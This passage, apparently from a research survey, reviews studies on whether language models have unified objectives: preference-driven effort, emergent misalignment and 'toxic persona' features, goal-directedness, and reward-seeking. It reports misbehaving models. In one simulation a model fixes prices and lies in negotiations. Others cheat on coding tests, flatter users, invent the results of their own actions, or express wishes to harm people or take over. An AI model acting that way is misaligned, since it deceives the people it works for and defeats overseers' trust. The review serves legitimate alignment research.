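If a model's ranking of outcomes also motivates it, the model should work better when good work leads to an outcome it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the preference measurements in four areas, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, so the original finding holds for newer models.

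They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. For each task, the model wrote one entry with a highly ranked outcome at stake and another with a low-ranked one. Three other language models judged the pairs without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

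| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of decided contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well | No encouragement | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The result for highly ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. Encouragement improved the models' work, so they were not already working at their limit. Stating harmful consequences made the work worse, so the models did not ignore every stated consequence. A learned aversion to harmful requests could explain this even if the models don't weigh outcomes.

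The experiment is strong evidence against the measured ranking being an objective that governs everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out every objective. A model that aimed only to complete its assigned task might ignore who benefits from a prize, and a model might also treat the sponsor as fictional. Preferences may matter more elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

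### Narrow training with wide effects

Another sign of unity is that training a model to change one small part of its behaviour can change its behaviour elsewhere. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

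*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect after training on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, rose from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

This is hard to explain if a model is a set of independent heuristics, because training on bad financial advice should then have little effect on its other answers. Some shared part of the model must influence many kinds of answer. To find that part, researchers use *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features. Researchers can then steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while it writes.

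*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies one feature as the strongest influence towards misalignment. In the pre-training documents, quotations from morally questionable characters activate it most strongly, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

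A feature can affect many answers without being a goal, just as sarcasm can be present throughout a conversation without directing it towards any result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect of narrow training as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how misaligned an answer would be by using the model's internal activity on the same question before that training. The new behaviour therefore depends on associations the model already had, as well as on the narrow training.

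All these models had broad pre-training, so the experiments can't show whether breadth created the shared features. They do show that a broadly trained model's behaviours can be linked, which is a problem for the simplest version of the skills view.

### How fully do models pursue a given goal?

Even a model with no objective of its own might pursue the user's goal single-mindedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for a goal they are given:

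goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy. Suppose a random choice gives a 15 cm tower on average, and the model is good enough at measuring to build one of 17 cm. If its towers average 16.2 cm, it has achieved 1.2 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A model that is bad at measuring can therefore still score 1 if it does the best it can.

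Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. They gave each model a measuring task on its own to find out how well it could measure, and also a larger task in which measuring was only the first step. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

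The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its estimated ability.

These results are evidence against the idea that broad training automatically makes models wholeheartedly pursue whatever goal they are given. They are weaker evidence about whether models have lasting objectives. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly, and either habit would discourage extra measurements. An agent pursuing a different goal could also score low. The study didn't vary the breadth of training, and it excluded reasoning models because they often made up the results of their own actions.

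*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found some evidence for both general goal pursuit and specialised heuristics. The agent it tested coped when the researchers transformed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve one goal in order to reach another. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals could sway it. An agent that planned reliably towards its goal should ignore such cues, while one following a heuristic such as "head for whatever looks like a target" would respond to them.

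### Are the mistakes systematic or erratic?

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study models' errors. They gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, all the error is bias. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

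The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. Even then, the longer attempts were more incoherent, although average accuracy was similar.

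Larger models did not consistently behave more coherently. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

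Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes beyond their measurements. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. For example, if bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

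Erratic answers can also come from ignorance. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when she doesn't know the answer, and her guesses will vary. Hägele and colleagues' method needs a known right answer, so it works best on tasks where a hidden goal has little opportunity to appear. They accept that bias could dominate when the training reward is wrong.

Models can also misbehave quite consistently in pursuit of a goal they have been given. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This looks like goal pursuit, but the goal came from the instructions.

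### A character instead of an objective

The features behind emergent misalignment suggest another source of unity, the persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A person who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what she writes.

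Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model behaves consistently across tasks because post-training uses the same character for all of them. But a character can be consistent without pursuing one result across situations. For example, a kind and careful assistant may help with a tax form and then a poem without doing one for the sake of the other.

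This would explain emergent misalignment. A person who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. When researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code, the same training no longer caused broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that following such a request is not evidence of malice. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt requested it.

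In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a behaviour spreads beyond the context in which a model learned it. They cite a chatbot that was rewarded for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and then mentioned goblins in other conversations. They propose that models have a default persona that influences all the others, so the effects of training that changes this default should spread widely.

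Researchers trained two models on four behaviours, each under 15 different opening instructions, producing 120 trained versions. They measured how close each instruction was to the default persona by comparing the model's average internal activity with and without the instruction. The closer the instruction was to the default, the more widely the behaviour learned under it spread. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness of spread was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

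Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance by first training the model to respond to a "playful" instruction either as it would by default or as it would under an "angel" persona. They then taught it a new behaviour under the same instruction. The table shows how narrow that new behaviour was, measured as the behaviour's rate under the training instruction minus its average rate under other instructions, in percentage points.

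| Earlier training | Mentioning goblins | Endorsing users' wrong answers | Cheating on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful replies matched to default | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful replies matched to angel | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |

Matching the default replies made all three behaviours spread more. Matching the angel persona had a weaker effect, and it also moved the playful persona only part of the way towards the default. These results are good evidence for a shared component that training can change, but weaker evidence that the component is a character, because average internal activity also reflects an instruction's wording and topic.

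Different traits may also spread in different ways. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studied five fairly small models and found that a persona's strength in its training domain often predicted its strength elsewhere. Unsafe behaviour spread more when training changed the earlier layers of a network, but the choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Traits that all belonged to one indivisible character should spread in more similar ways.

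A character can also have a lasting goal. When Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to say that it was hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think the model took this from such stories, since its post-training is unlikely to have encouraged it. They are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goal pursuit in these systems, or whether the underlying network could have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them.

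### A goal that fits every environment

Reinforcement learning in many environments could favour a motive that pre-training did not supply. The tasks vary, from writing working code to producing a correct proof, but every environment rewards success. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may therefore favour a motive such as "get a high reward in this episode". This motive is simple and applies in every environment, which is an advantage in the behavioural selection model. Breadth would then itself favour such a motive because, as Ruthenis argued, fewer goals fit all the environments as their variety grows.

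The argument is theoretical, and training could produce other results, such as a patchwork of narrower motives, which Redwood Research calls a "kludge", or an agent that has a long-term goal and earns reward only to gain influence later. The latter needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating, and that reasoning might fade if training never requires it. *Fitness-Seekers* reports signs of reward-seeking in some current models but says it is far from certain that training will produce reward-seeking agents.

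An agent that wants reward only in the current episode would not have a lasting objective in the full sense. It would apply the same rule everywhere, but unlike an agent that wanted to keep its influence over the AI's future behaviour, it would have no reason to give up reward now for reward in a later episode.

Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that could help distinguish an AI that cares only about the current reward from one that wants lasting influence. Developers would give the AI real control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about the current reward should do so if it believes the offer, while one that wants lasting influence might hold back because misbehaving could stop developers from deploying it.
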